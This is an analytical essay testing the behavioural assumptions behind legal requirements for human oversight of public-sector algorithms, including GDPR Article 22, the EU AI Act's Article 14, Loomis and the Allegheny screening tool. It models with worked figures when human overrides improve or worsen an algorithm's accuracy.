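# Does human oversight of algorithms work? Testing the assumptions behind the rules

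## What do the rules on human oversight require, and what do they assume about people?

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person monitors its outputs and can reject them, change them or stop the system. Courts, welfare offices and police forces use algorithms to help decide whom to release before trial, who gets a benefit and whose face matches a suspect's. Laws in many countries allow these uses as long as a person oversees the algorithm. Lawmakers expect that person to catch the algorithm's mistakes and notice what is unusual about a case.

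*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) describes one such arrangement, in the child welfare service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Staff see this estimate as a score and decide whether to investigate. The county insists that the score does not dictate the decision and that supervisors keep full discretion. Suppose that the score is high, but the caller has described little more than an untidy kitchen. The family may have a history that the caller doesn't know about, or the model may give too much weight to old records. The caseworker cannot find out that day which is true, but she still has to decide whether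 to follow the score.

The caseworker is the overseer, the person who supervises the algorithm. If she closes the case despite the high score, her decision is an override because it departs from the algorithm's output. Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system, and psychologists divide it into two kinds of error. An overseer makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite contradicting evidence, for example by sending an investigator because of a score that she can see is based on another family's records. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example when the score is low and so she never reads the worrying note from the child's school. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A measure against one fault can make the other worse.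 A caseworker who distrusts every score will make few commission errors but will also reject much sound advice.

Researchers define "oversight" differently. Green limits the term to human judgment at the moment when an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system by monitoring it and intervening. This includes both a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient and a designer who watches for a slow decline in the system's performance across many patients and retrains it. The designer's work may protect future patients but doesn't help current ones. The rules in Green's survey concern people in the radiologist's position.

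Even there, the word covers two different jobs. Some overseers, like the caseworker, must approve each decision before anything happens. Others, like the operator who supervises an autonomous vehicle, monitor a system that acts by itself and step in when something goes wrong. An inattentive approver still signs off on decisions, so the main danger is a commission error, whereas an inattentive monitor does nothing, so the main danger is an omission error. A rule that requires "human oversight" may therefore call for either of two skills, and evidence that people have one would not show that they have the other.

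### Three approaches in 41 policies

To find out what policymakers ask of overseers, Green studied 41 documents. Twenty-three were proposed or passed legislation, and eight were guidance from governments and the bodies they appoint. The other ten, which included manuals, agency policies and court rulings, concerned two controversial American uses of risk scores: criminal justice and the Allegheny tool. Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and looked for documentation from the vendors and agencies that run the scores. He kept every document that gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms.

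He then coded them inductively, starting without fixed categories. He identified each document's central principle and grouped documents whose key phrases matched. This produced three groups, with 20 documents that restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 that emphasise human discretion, and seven that call for "meaningful" human input.

These counts show which ideas recur, but they are a poor guide to how common each idea is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents in the discretion group are there only because Green searched for papers on American risk scores. Similarly, 20 similar laws are not 20 separate judgments that the approach works, since many legislatures borrowed their wording from the European Union.

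The text they borrowed is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. In practice this is a general ban with exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, lists contractual necessity and explicit consent among them. Kenya and South Africa have similar default bans. Brazil and Uganda permit fully automated decisions but require protections for the people they affect. A common protection is the right to ask a human to review the decision afterwards, which Green finds in 12 of 19 policies (elsewhere he gives the total as 20).

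The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so on a literal reading it no longer applies once a caseworker signs the decision. The rule then protects people only if the caseworker's presence changes what happens when the machine is wrong. The right to a later review also depends on the assumptions that people who receive a bad decision will know to complain and that the reviewer will see the system's error.

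The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment would abandon the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on the whole GDPR proposal on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final text.

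The 14 documents on discretion go further and give the human the final say. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an example. In the 2021 version, which Green quotes, federal agencies making decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact must build in specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". This requirement adds something only if the official weighs the case, but an official could meet it by just signing off on the algorithm's output.

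Courts have reasoned in a similar way. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may use a risk score when they sentence a defendant. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within the next two years. By Green's account, the court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect but allowed its use because judges keep discretion over how to use the score. They were to "exercise discretion when assessing a COMPAS risk score with respect to each individual defendant". Indiana's Supreme Court had taken a similar position in *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Relying on judges' discretion is a sensible answer to the objection that a statistical tool ignores the individual. But it makes judges responsible for correcting the tool's imperfections, so they must be able to tell which defendants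 the score misdescribes.

Vendors and agencies also rely on staff discretion. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, admitted that the tool can make mistakes and advised agencies to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County was more explicit and claimed that its tool has few if any unintended adverse effects "given workers' willingness to use their own discretion". The claim about its workers' willingness is factual and could be checked.

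In the seven remaining documents, the drafters recognized that a person can be present and contribute nothing. In joint guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The British regulator wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. Washington State allows government agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green extracts three components from them. Overseers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green doubts that people can do this reliably. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act belongs to this group, and the resulting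 law spells out the overseer's tasks in far more detail.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates credit, and systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, and partly on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the consolidated text of 27 July, marks no change to this article.

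Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This assumes that every such system the Act allows on the market can be designed this way. Some may work too fast, or fail too subtly, for any interface to make oversight effective.

Under paragraph 2, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This assumes that a system with an overseer does less harm than the same system without one. The overseer's job is also harder than it may look, because the errors that reach the overseer are the ones that engineers and testers failed to remove.

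Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build a measure into the product or identify one for the deployer to carry out, but in both cases the provider chooses it before the system goes on sale. This assumes that a provider can predict during design how people in a hospital or a benefits agency will behave when they use the product. It also assumes that somebody knows which measures are stronger than others, because matching measures to risk requires that knowledge.

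The best-known duties are in paragraph 4, which requires providers to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. This obliges providers to make those things possible. The rule protects people only if overseers then do them, and each of the five points assumes that they will.

Under point (a), overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it closely enough to detect and deal with anomalies. This assumes that people can learn where a system tends to fail, and that they will then notice a failure when it occurs, perhaps after hours in which everything else has gone well. The first assumption could be true even if the second is false.

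Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on outputs automatically or too much, which the Act calls by the psychologists' term, automation bias. This duty makes sense only if awareness changes behaviour. Overseers would have to keep the warning in mind through months of routine work and follow wrong advice less often because of it. But a caseworker can know that she tends to trust the score and still have no idea which of today's scores to distrust. In its discussion of checklists, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) raises the possibility that an auditor might tick the duty off once somebody has told the overseer about the bias. Article 14 has no matching clause on algorithm aversion, although an overseer who rejects good advice can also do harm.

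Point (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. This can be harder than it sounds. The Allegheny score, for example, estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, but a hurried reader could easily take it for the chance that someone is hurting the child now. Point (c) assumes that suitable tools prevent such misreadings, and that people who interpret an output correctly make better decisions with it.

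Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide against using the system in any particular situation, or to disregard or reverse its output. This is the easiest clause to satisfy on paper, since a line in a job description is enough. It also makes a more demanding assumption about behaviour, which is that overseers use this power, and mostly on outputs that are wrong.

Point (e) adds a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This suits the monitor's role more than the approver's. The button helps if the overseer sees trouble early enough and is willing to interrupt a service that other people depend on. It also depends on engineering, because the system must have a safe state to halt in.

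Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the double check disproportionate. How much the second check helps depends on how independent the two people's errors are. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If they are fooled by the same pairs of similar faces, both will confirm one in ten, the same rate as one person checking alone.

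Outside Article 14, deployers of high-risk systems must also ensure that their overseers are competent, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the July amendments kept this duty. The amendments did weaken the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now have to take measures that support its development.

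### When Article 14 will apply

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law came into force, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards for compliance as one reason for the delay. The new dates do not depend on those standards being ready, however, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies against planning for another extension.

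The Act will apply to high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office could therefore run an unchanged scoring system for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

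Nobody can yet judge Article 14 by its results, so evidence about its assumptions has to come from experiments and from places where people already supervise algorithms under other rules. The table lists the main rules, the behaviour each one assumes, and an observation that would count against that assumption.

| Rule | Assumed behaviour | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person who takes part in a decision changes it when the machine is wrong | Reviewers approve wrong outputs about as often as right ones |
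| Canada's directive (2021 version) | The official who takes the final decision weighs the case | Officials reach opposite decisions on identical files when the system gives opposite outputs |
| *State v. Loomis* | Judges recognise the defendants whom the score misdescribes | Judges depart from accurate scores as readily as from inaccurate ones |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers who understand a system's limits notice when it fails | Overseers can list the limits and still miss the failures |
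| Article 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias reduces it | Overseers follow wrong advice equally often with and without a warning |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Interpretation tools help overseers read outputs correctly and decide better | Decisions are no better with the tools, or wrong outputs become more convincing |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Overseers use their power to override mostly on wrong outputs | Overrides introduce more mistakes than they remove |
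| Article 14(4)(e) | Overseers see trouble in time and stop the system | Overseers press the button too late or never |
| Article 14(5) | A second checker catches what the first one missed | The second checker confirms nearly every false match that the first confirmed |

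## Why should these assumptions be treated as claims that could be false?

The assumptions in the table concern what people do, and lawmakers have mostly taken them for granted. Green found that policymakers who call for human oversight appeal to values such as rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. When they cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to raise concerns, particularly that people rely on algorithms too much. Yet governments often defend the algorithms themselves as an "evidence-based" practice.

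The case for testing the assumptions has five premises:

1. The law permits an agency to use an algorithm because a person will supervise it.
2. The supervision protects people only if overseers behave in certain ways, such as noticing errors and overriding the right outputs.
3. Whether overseers behave in those ways is a matter of fact.
4. Intuition is a poor guide to that fact.
5. A safeguard that fails can do more harm than no safeguard.

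If all five are true, governments should find out whether overseers behave as they must for the rules to work, and should not count an overseer's presence as protection until they know. An untested assumption can still be true, so the argument does not show that oversight fails or give agencies a reason to dismiss their overseers and let algorithms run alone. Green rejects both that response and giving up algorithms altogether. He proposes that agencies must produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm, but this needs a further argument about who should bear the burden of proof.

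The first three premises need little defence. *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, clearly made permission depend on supervision. The AI Act is a less clear case because oversight is only one of its protections. Whether a caseworker rejects a mistaken score is a matter of fact, just like whether the score was mistaken. The claims about intuition and harm are easier to dispute.

### Why intuition is a poor guide

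Industrial control rooms provide the classic reasons to doubt what most people would expect, that two checks are safer than one and that watching a machine is easier than doing its job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed plants where machines had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed to watch them and step in when something went wrong. She wrote that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but leave him whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

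One of those tasks is monitoring, which is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log may not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers can install an alarm, but somebody has to notice when it stops working.

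Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks him to check that it is doing the job well. The computer decides faster than he can, considers more variables and applies its criteria more exactly, so he cannot retrace its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the plant because human judgment was inadequate, that judgment is also a poor standard for the machine.

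Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. A caseworker who has always seen the score before deciding might likewise never learn to judge a call without it.

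Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's studies, and conditions in a courtroom differ from those in a chemical plant. A judge takes one case at a time instead of watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit matters more for someone monitoring an autonomous vehicle. The difficulty of checking a better performer carries over more directly, as an example adapted from *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, shows. Suppose that an AI system gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors working alone get 80% right, that each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and that the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. Among 100 patients, the two will disagree about 26. The system will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about eight. If the doctor overrides the system whenever she disagrees, she will get 80 diagnoses right, the same as she would alone. If she never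 overrides it, she will get 90. To do better than that, she has to know when to trust her own judgment over the system's.

Sometimes she can know this. A patient may mention a symptom missing from the record, or a caller may tell a caseworker something that no database contains. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for overseers who have information the algorithm lacks. But the example shows that a second check can be useless, or even harmful, when the person doing it is competent and conscientious.

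Intuitions about remedies can also be wrong. People often suggest keeping operators alert by giving them more to react to, but Bainbridge warned that if designers did this by making the computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. She also described a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training because their operators rarely get to practise, whereas an agency that has just bought a very accurate algorithm would probably expect to spend less.

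### Treating a rule as a trial

The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same point about public policy in general. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he complained that politicians advocate reforms "as though they were certain to be successful". An official who has promised success cannot risk discovering a failure. Campbell called such officials "trapped". He wanted them to commit to solving the problem rather than to one solution. They would try policy A, and if nothing had improved significantly after five years, they would move on to policy B.

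Campbell's main example shows how easily an untested policy can look like a success. After Connecticut had a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, its governor cracked down severely on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell and a colleague looked at a longer series of years and found that deaths had often risen or fallen by similar amounts without a crackdown. The governor had also acted after an exceptionally bad year, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever the policy. Campbell eventually concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but the governor's comparison could not have shown this.

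Agencies that add human reviewers after a scandal are in the governor's position, because complaints will probably fall the next year even if the reviewers approve everything. They may also be trapped in Campbell's sense. If a county is allowed to use a risk score because its staff supervise it, an honest measurement of how well they do so could lead the county to lose that permission. Campbell noted, with some irony, that the most dependable way for a trapped official to get a favourable evaluation is to collect testimonials. A survey in which caseworkers say they feel free to disagree with the algorithm would provide such testimonials.

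Campbell preferred randomised trials where officials could run them, and otherwise the best comparison available, interpreted with care. He did not think every policy must wait for a perfect experiment. So officials can introduce oversight now and still treat it as a trial, provided somebody plans to measure the result and is prepared to change course.

### How a failed safeguard can do harm

Green argues that a useless safeguard does more harm than just wasting money. He identifies two flaws in oversight policies. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms. They give officials and the public a false sense of security, and they shift the blame for failures from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

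An invented example shows how false security could lead to harm. Suppose that caseworkers without an algorithm get 150 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and that an algorithm alone would get 200 wrong. The county council would never approve the algorithm alone, but it agrees after the vendor promises that overseers will catch half of the errors, leaving 100. In practice, the overseers reduce the total only to 180. The promise of oversight has therefore led to 30 more errors than before, even though the overseers prevent 20 that the algorithm would have made alone.

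Green thinks *Loomis* went wrong in a similar way. The court required agencies to give judges a list of concerns about COMPAS, and it upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so. In his view, the court relied on judges' discretion to ease its worries about the tool, but the tool stayed the same. He makes a related complaint about Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

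These cases show officials using oversight to justify an algorithm, but not that they would have rejected it otherwise. The evidence about the public is more direct. According to an In-Mind article, a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part in the process, and there is strong evidence that this makes people more willing to adopt AI. People tend to assume that the human can prevent bad outcomes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision or answer for it. Patients may therefore trust a diagnosis more because a doctor has approved it, even if the doctor cannot tell whether it is right.

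That last step is an inference from the other findings. Greater comfort is a mistake only where the human adds nothing, and some of the people in these studies were imagining future uses of AI rather than reacting to a system they knew. In a more direct experiment, researchers would show people the same system with the same error rate, with and without an ineffective overseer, and ask whether they would accept it.

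Green's point about blame draws on an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, but that this protects the technology at the operator's expense. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The designers of the control room and the managers who had put off dealing with clogged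 filters received much less attention.

Her second case also illustrates the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they steer. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

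Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not extend it to legal liability. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and lawyers sued the manufacturer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already spent months on the causes and traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

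A wrongful arrest in Detroit fits that pattern. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. By Green's account, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that the investigation had failed, not facial recognition. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserve some of the blame, and Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But they had not chosen the system, and disciplining them did not make it more accurate.

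Accident stories can be chosen to fit an argument, so an experiment is useful here. People blame the driver when an ordinary car hits a pedestrian and the manufacturer when a fully autonomous car does, according to a summary by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports an online study in which participants put most of the blame for crashes of partially automated cars on the driver. The researchers consider this unreasonable, because drivers find it difficult to stay vigilant and to take over immediately when the automation fails.

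This supports Elish's idea, at least for cars. Welfare offices may be different, since a wrong decision about benefits seldom has a single moment when someone should have intervened. Evidence of misplaced blame also doesn't show that decisions get worse. Vendors who escape blame plausibly have less reason to fix their products, but neither Elish's cases nor the driving study measures this. The evidence shows that a failed safeguard can do harm, but not how often it does.

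### Do governments owe people a human decision anyway?

Someone could accept everything so far and still want a person to decide. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) collects reasons for human oversight from the literature, and accuracy is only one of them. Another is responsibility, since a person, unlike a machine, can answer for a decision and compensate a victim. A third is empathy. In the paper's hypothetical example, a teacher notices that a student keeps failing, talks to him and learns that he is looking after his siblings at home. The teacher can then extend the student's deadlines, whereas a system that applies one standard to everybody would record another failure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related complaint that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the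 person the decision affects.

Green partly agrees. He accepts, citing Reuben Binns, that justice to individuals requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. But he adds, citing Aziz Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The objection therefore succeeds against the view that oversight is worthless unless it reduces errors. For example, a defendant may have a right to a hearing even if hearings produce slightly more mistakes than a formula would.

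But a right to a hearing also depends on how reviewers behave. The teacher helps the student because she talks to him and then changes something. If she had only clicked "confirm" on his grade, a human would have made the decision, but without empathy. Anyone who defends review on grounds of dignity therefore also has assumptions to check, for example that reviewers read what people send them, give reasons that fit the case, and have the power to change the outcome. Whether they do is still a question of fact, though answering it takes different measurements from a count of errors.

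One form of the objection does defeat the argument. Some people may hold that a human decision has value simply because a human made it, however carelessly, and no experiment could count against that view. But a government that holds this view should not also present the reviewer as a protection against the algorithm's mistakes.

### Do laws make predictions?

Another objection is that laws are not factual claims. A law sets out aims and duties, and a duty cannot be false. On this view, careless overseers do not refute Article 14, just as speeding drivers do not refute the speed limit.

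This is right about the duty itself. But suppose a town allows heavy lorries past a school on the condition that they keep to 20 miles an hour. The limit is neither true nor false, but the town still needs to know whether the lorries obey it, because it let them in on that condition. Oversight rules grant permission in the same way. Lawmakers have also stated what they expect oversight to do. In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission asserted that human oversight, along with other measures, was "strictly necessary" to mitigate risks to safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues point out that although the literature often gives human autonomy as the purpose of oversight, the final Act says the purpose is to prevent or reduce risk, which a measure can fail to do.

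A defender of the duty could argue that it will change behaviour over time, as companies build better interfaces and agencies hire better staff. That may well happen, but it is also a prediction, which somebody could check a few years after the rules take effect.

### Is the case against oversight one-sided?

Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people failing at oversight, but the case for testing would be just as strong if the evidence were evenly divided. His conclusion does affect how worried we should be, and there are reasons to treat it with caution. He explains how he searched for policies but describes no comparable search for behavioural studies, so readers cannot tell what he may have missed. He does mention contrary evidence, including an evaluation in which Allegheny staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he expects that better design could improve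 oversight somewhat. In-Mind is milder, describing the effectiveness of oversight as uncertain and noting some promising examples.

Part of Green's case would stand even if overseers were perfect. He argues that flawless supervision would make it harder to oppose systems that are unjust in themselves, such as police facial recognition, because critics could no longer object that the systems are inaccurate. This is a moral claim, so studies of overseers cannot settle it. Readers who think accurate facial recognition is acceptable will see no harm in supervision that makes it accurate.

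A critic could also say that Green compares oversight with an ideal that no institution meets. Caseworkers make mistakes without algorithms too, and an overseer who catches one error in five may be better than nobody. In the invented county, the overseers were an improvement if the county would have used the algorithm anyway, but they contributed to the harm if their presence persuaded the council to use it. Judging real results also depends on what would have happened without oversight. In-Mind reports that where AI systems are better than people at a task, the two together may do slightly better than people alone but tend to do worse than the system alone. An agency whose caseworkers had no algorithm before could call that a success, while an agency that could have automated the decision would be spending money on overseers and getting worse results.

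## What would it mean for oversight to work?

Whether oversight works depends on what it is compared with. The human-alone baseline is how well the overseers would do without the algorithm, and the algorithm-alone baseline is how well the algorithm would do without oversight.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, current legislation does not define the criteria for adequate supervision. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest that oversight could count as successful if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the human alone. The 48 doctors and final-year medical students in their experiment did worse than the AI while it was reliable. Once it began to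 fail, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it.

The right baseline depends on the claim being made. A county deciding whether to buy a risk score should ask how well its caseworkers do without one. But if the county defends the score by promising that staff will correct it, it has to compare staff using the score with the score alone, even where the law forbids full automation.

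Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is close to the aim stated in Article 14. An overseer who prevents three deaths may be worth having even if she adds ten trivial mistakes. Fairness is a separate test. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 errors among 500 men and 50 among 500 women. The overseer corrects 40 of the errors about men and 10 of those about women, and reverses no correct outputs. Both groups suffer fewer errors than before, but women now suffer four times as many as men.

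### The break-even rule

For decisions with two options, such as whether to investigate a family, a short calculation shows whether an overseer makes the algorithm's decisions more accurate. Call the algorithm's error rate *e*. The overseer's detection rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and her false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, and overriding a correct output always gives the wrong one. She therefore corrects a share *h·e* of all cases and spoils a share *f·(1−e)*. Accuracy rises only if

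*h·e* > *f·(1−e)*, which is the same as *h/f* > *(1−e)/e*.

Suppose the algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The overseer corrects 50 of the 100 errors, but she also reverses 90 of the 900 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Her detection rate (50%) is five times her false override rate (10%), but because there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, it would have to be more than nine times as high for her to improve accuracy. If she gets only 80% right when she works alone, 86% is still a clear improvement on her own performance.

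The doctor in the earlier example, who overrode a 90% accurate system whenever she disagreed with it, failed for the same reason. She was right 80% of the time regardless of what the system said, so she overrode 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct outputs, and the ratio between those rates is only four.

The requirement becomes much stricter as algorithms improve. At 99% accuracy, *h/f* must exceed 99. There are only ten errors in 1,000 cases, so even an overseer who catches all ten will lower accuracy if she reverses more than ten of the 990 correct outputs. She may also catch a smaller share of errors than before, because those that remain are probably subtler. Upgrading an algorithm could therefore make useful oversight harmful, even if the overseers work exactly as they did before.

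The rule needs adjusting when there are more than two options. A doctor may rightly reject one diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, so *h* should include only the errors she replaces with the right diagnosis. The rates are also averages, so a caseworker who fails the test overall might pass it in cases where a caller has told her something that isn't in the database. An agency could limit overrides to those cases.

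### When some mistakes cost more than others

Now suppose that each missed error does three times as much harm as a false override. Without oversight, the algorithm's 100 errors do 300 units of harm. With the overseer from the example, the 50 remaining errors do 150 units and the 90 false overrides do 90, for a total of 240. So oversight is worthwhile here even though it lowers accuracy, at least before counting the overseer's salary. In general, if a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false override, oversight reduces total harm when *k·h·e* > *f·(1−e)*. In this example, *k* has to be above 1.8.

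These weights should reflect the harm, whoever caused it, because leaving a child in danger is just as bad when a caseworker does it as when an algorithm does. A weight of three could be right if the algorithm's errors are mostly low scores for children in danger, while the caseworker's false overrides mostly send investigators to safe families. If she mostly closes cases that the algorithm rightly flagged, her mistakes should carry more weight.

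Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that legislators may have made a choice about these weights without stating it. They say one could read Article 14's exclusive focus on automation bias as a decision to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift power to the machine. They also warn that this focus could encourage providers to design systems whose overseers override too much, at the expense of deployers and the people affected. The break-even rule can help check whether that choice makes sense for a particular system, but only if somebody quantifies the harms.

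### Recognising errors and being ready to override

An overseer may have a high detection rate because she is good at recognising errors or just because she overrides a lot. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to separate these explanations. Psychologists developed the theory for judgments based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. In oversight, *sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell errors from correct outputs, and *response bias* is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

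In a simple model of oversight, each output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree, and she overrides it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If she lowers the threshold, she will catch more errors but also reverse more correct outputs. To catch more errors without reversing more correct outputs, she needs better evidence or more skill.

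In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z(h)* − *z(f)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The overseer in the example has *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, so *d′* = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. The table shows what happens if her sensitivity stays the same and only her threshold changes.

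| Overseer | Errors corrected, of 100 | Correct outputs reversed, of 900 | Accuracy | Cost if a missed error counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% | 300 |
| Reluctant to override | 15 | 9 | 90.6% | 264 |
| As in the example | 50 | 90 | 86% | 240 |
| Eager to override | 70 | 202 | 76.8% | 292 |

An agency that measured only how many errors overseers catch would prefer the eager overseer, although she is less accurate than a person working alone. Only the reluctant overseer improves on the algorithm's accuracy, and she does it by letting 85 errors through. Someone with this sensitivity could not raise accuracy by much more than half a percentage point at any threshold. If missed errors count triple, the overseer in the example does best of the four. Telling overseers to be more critical could therefore help or harm, depending on their current threshold and how serious each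 kind of mistake is.

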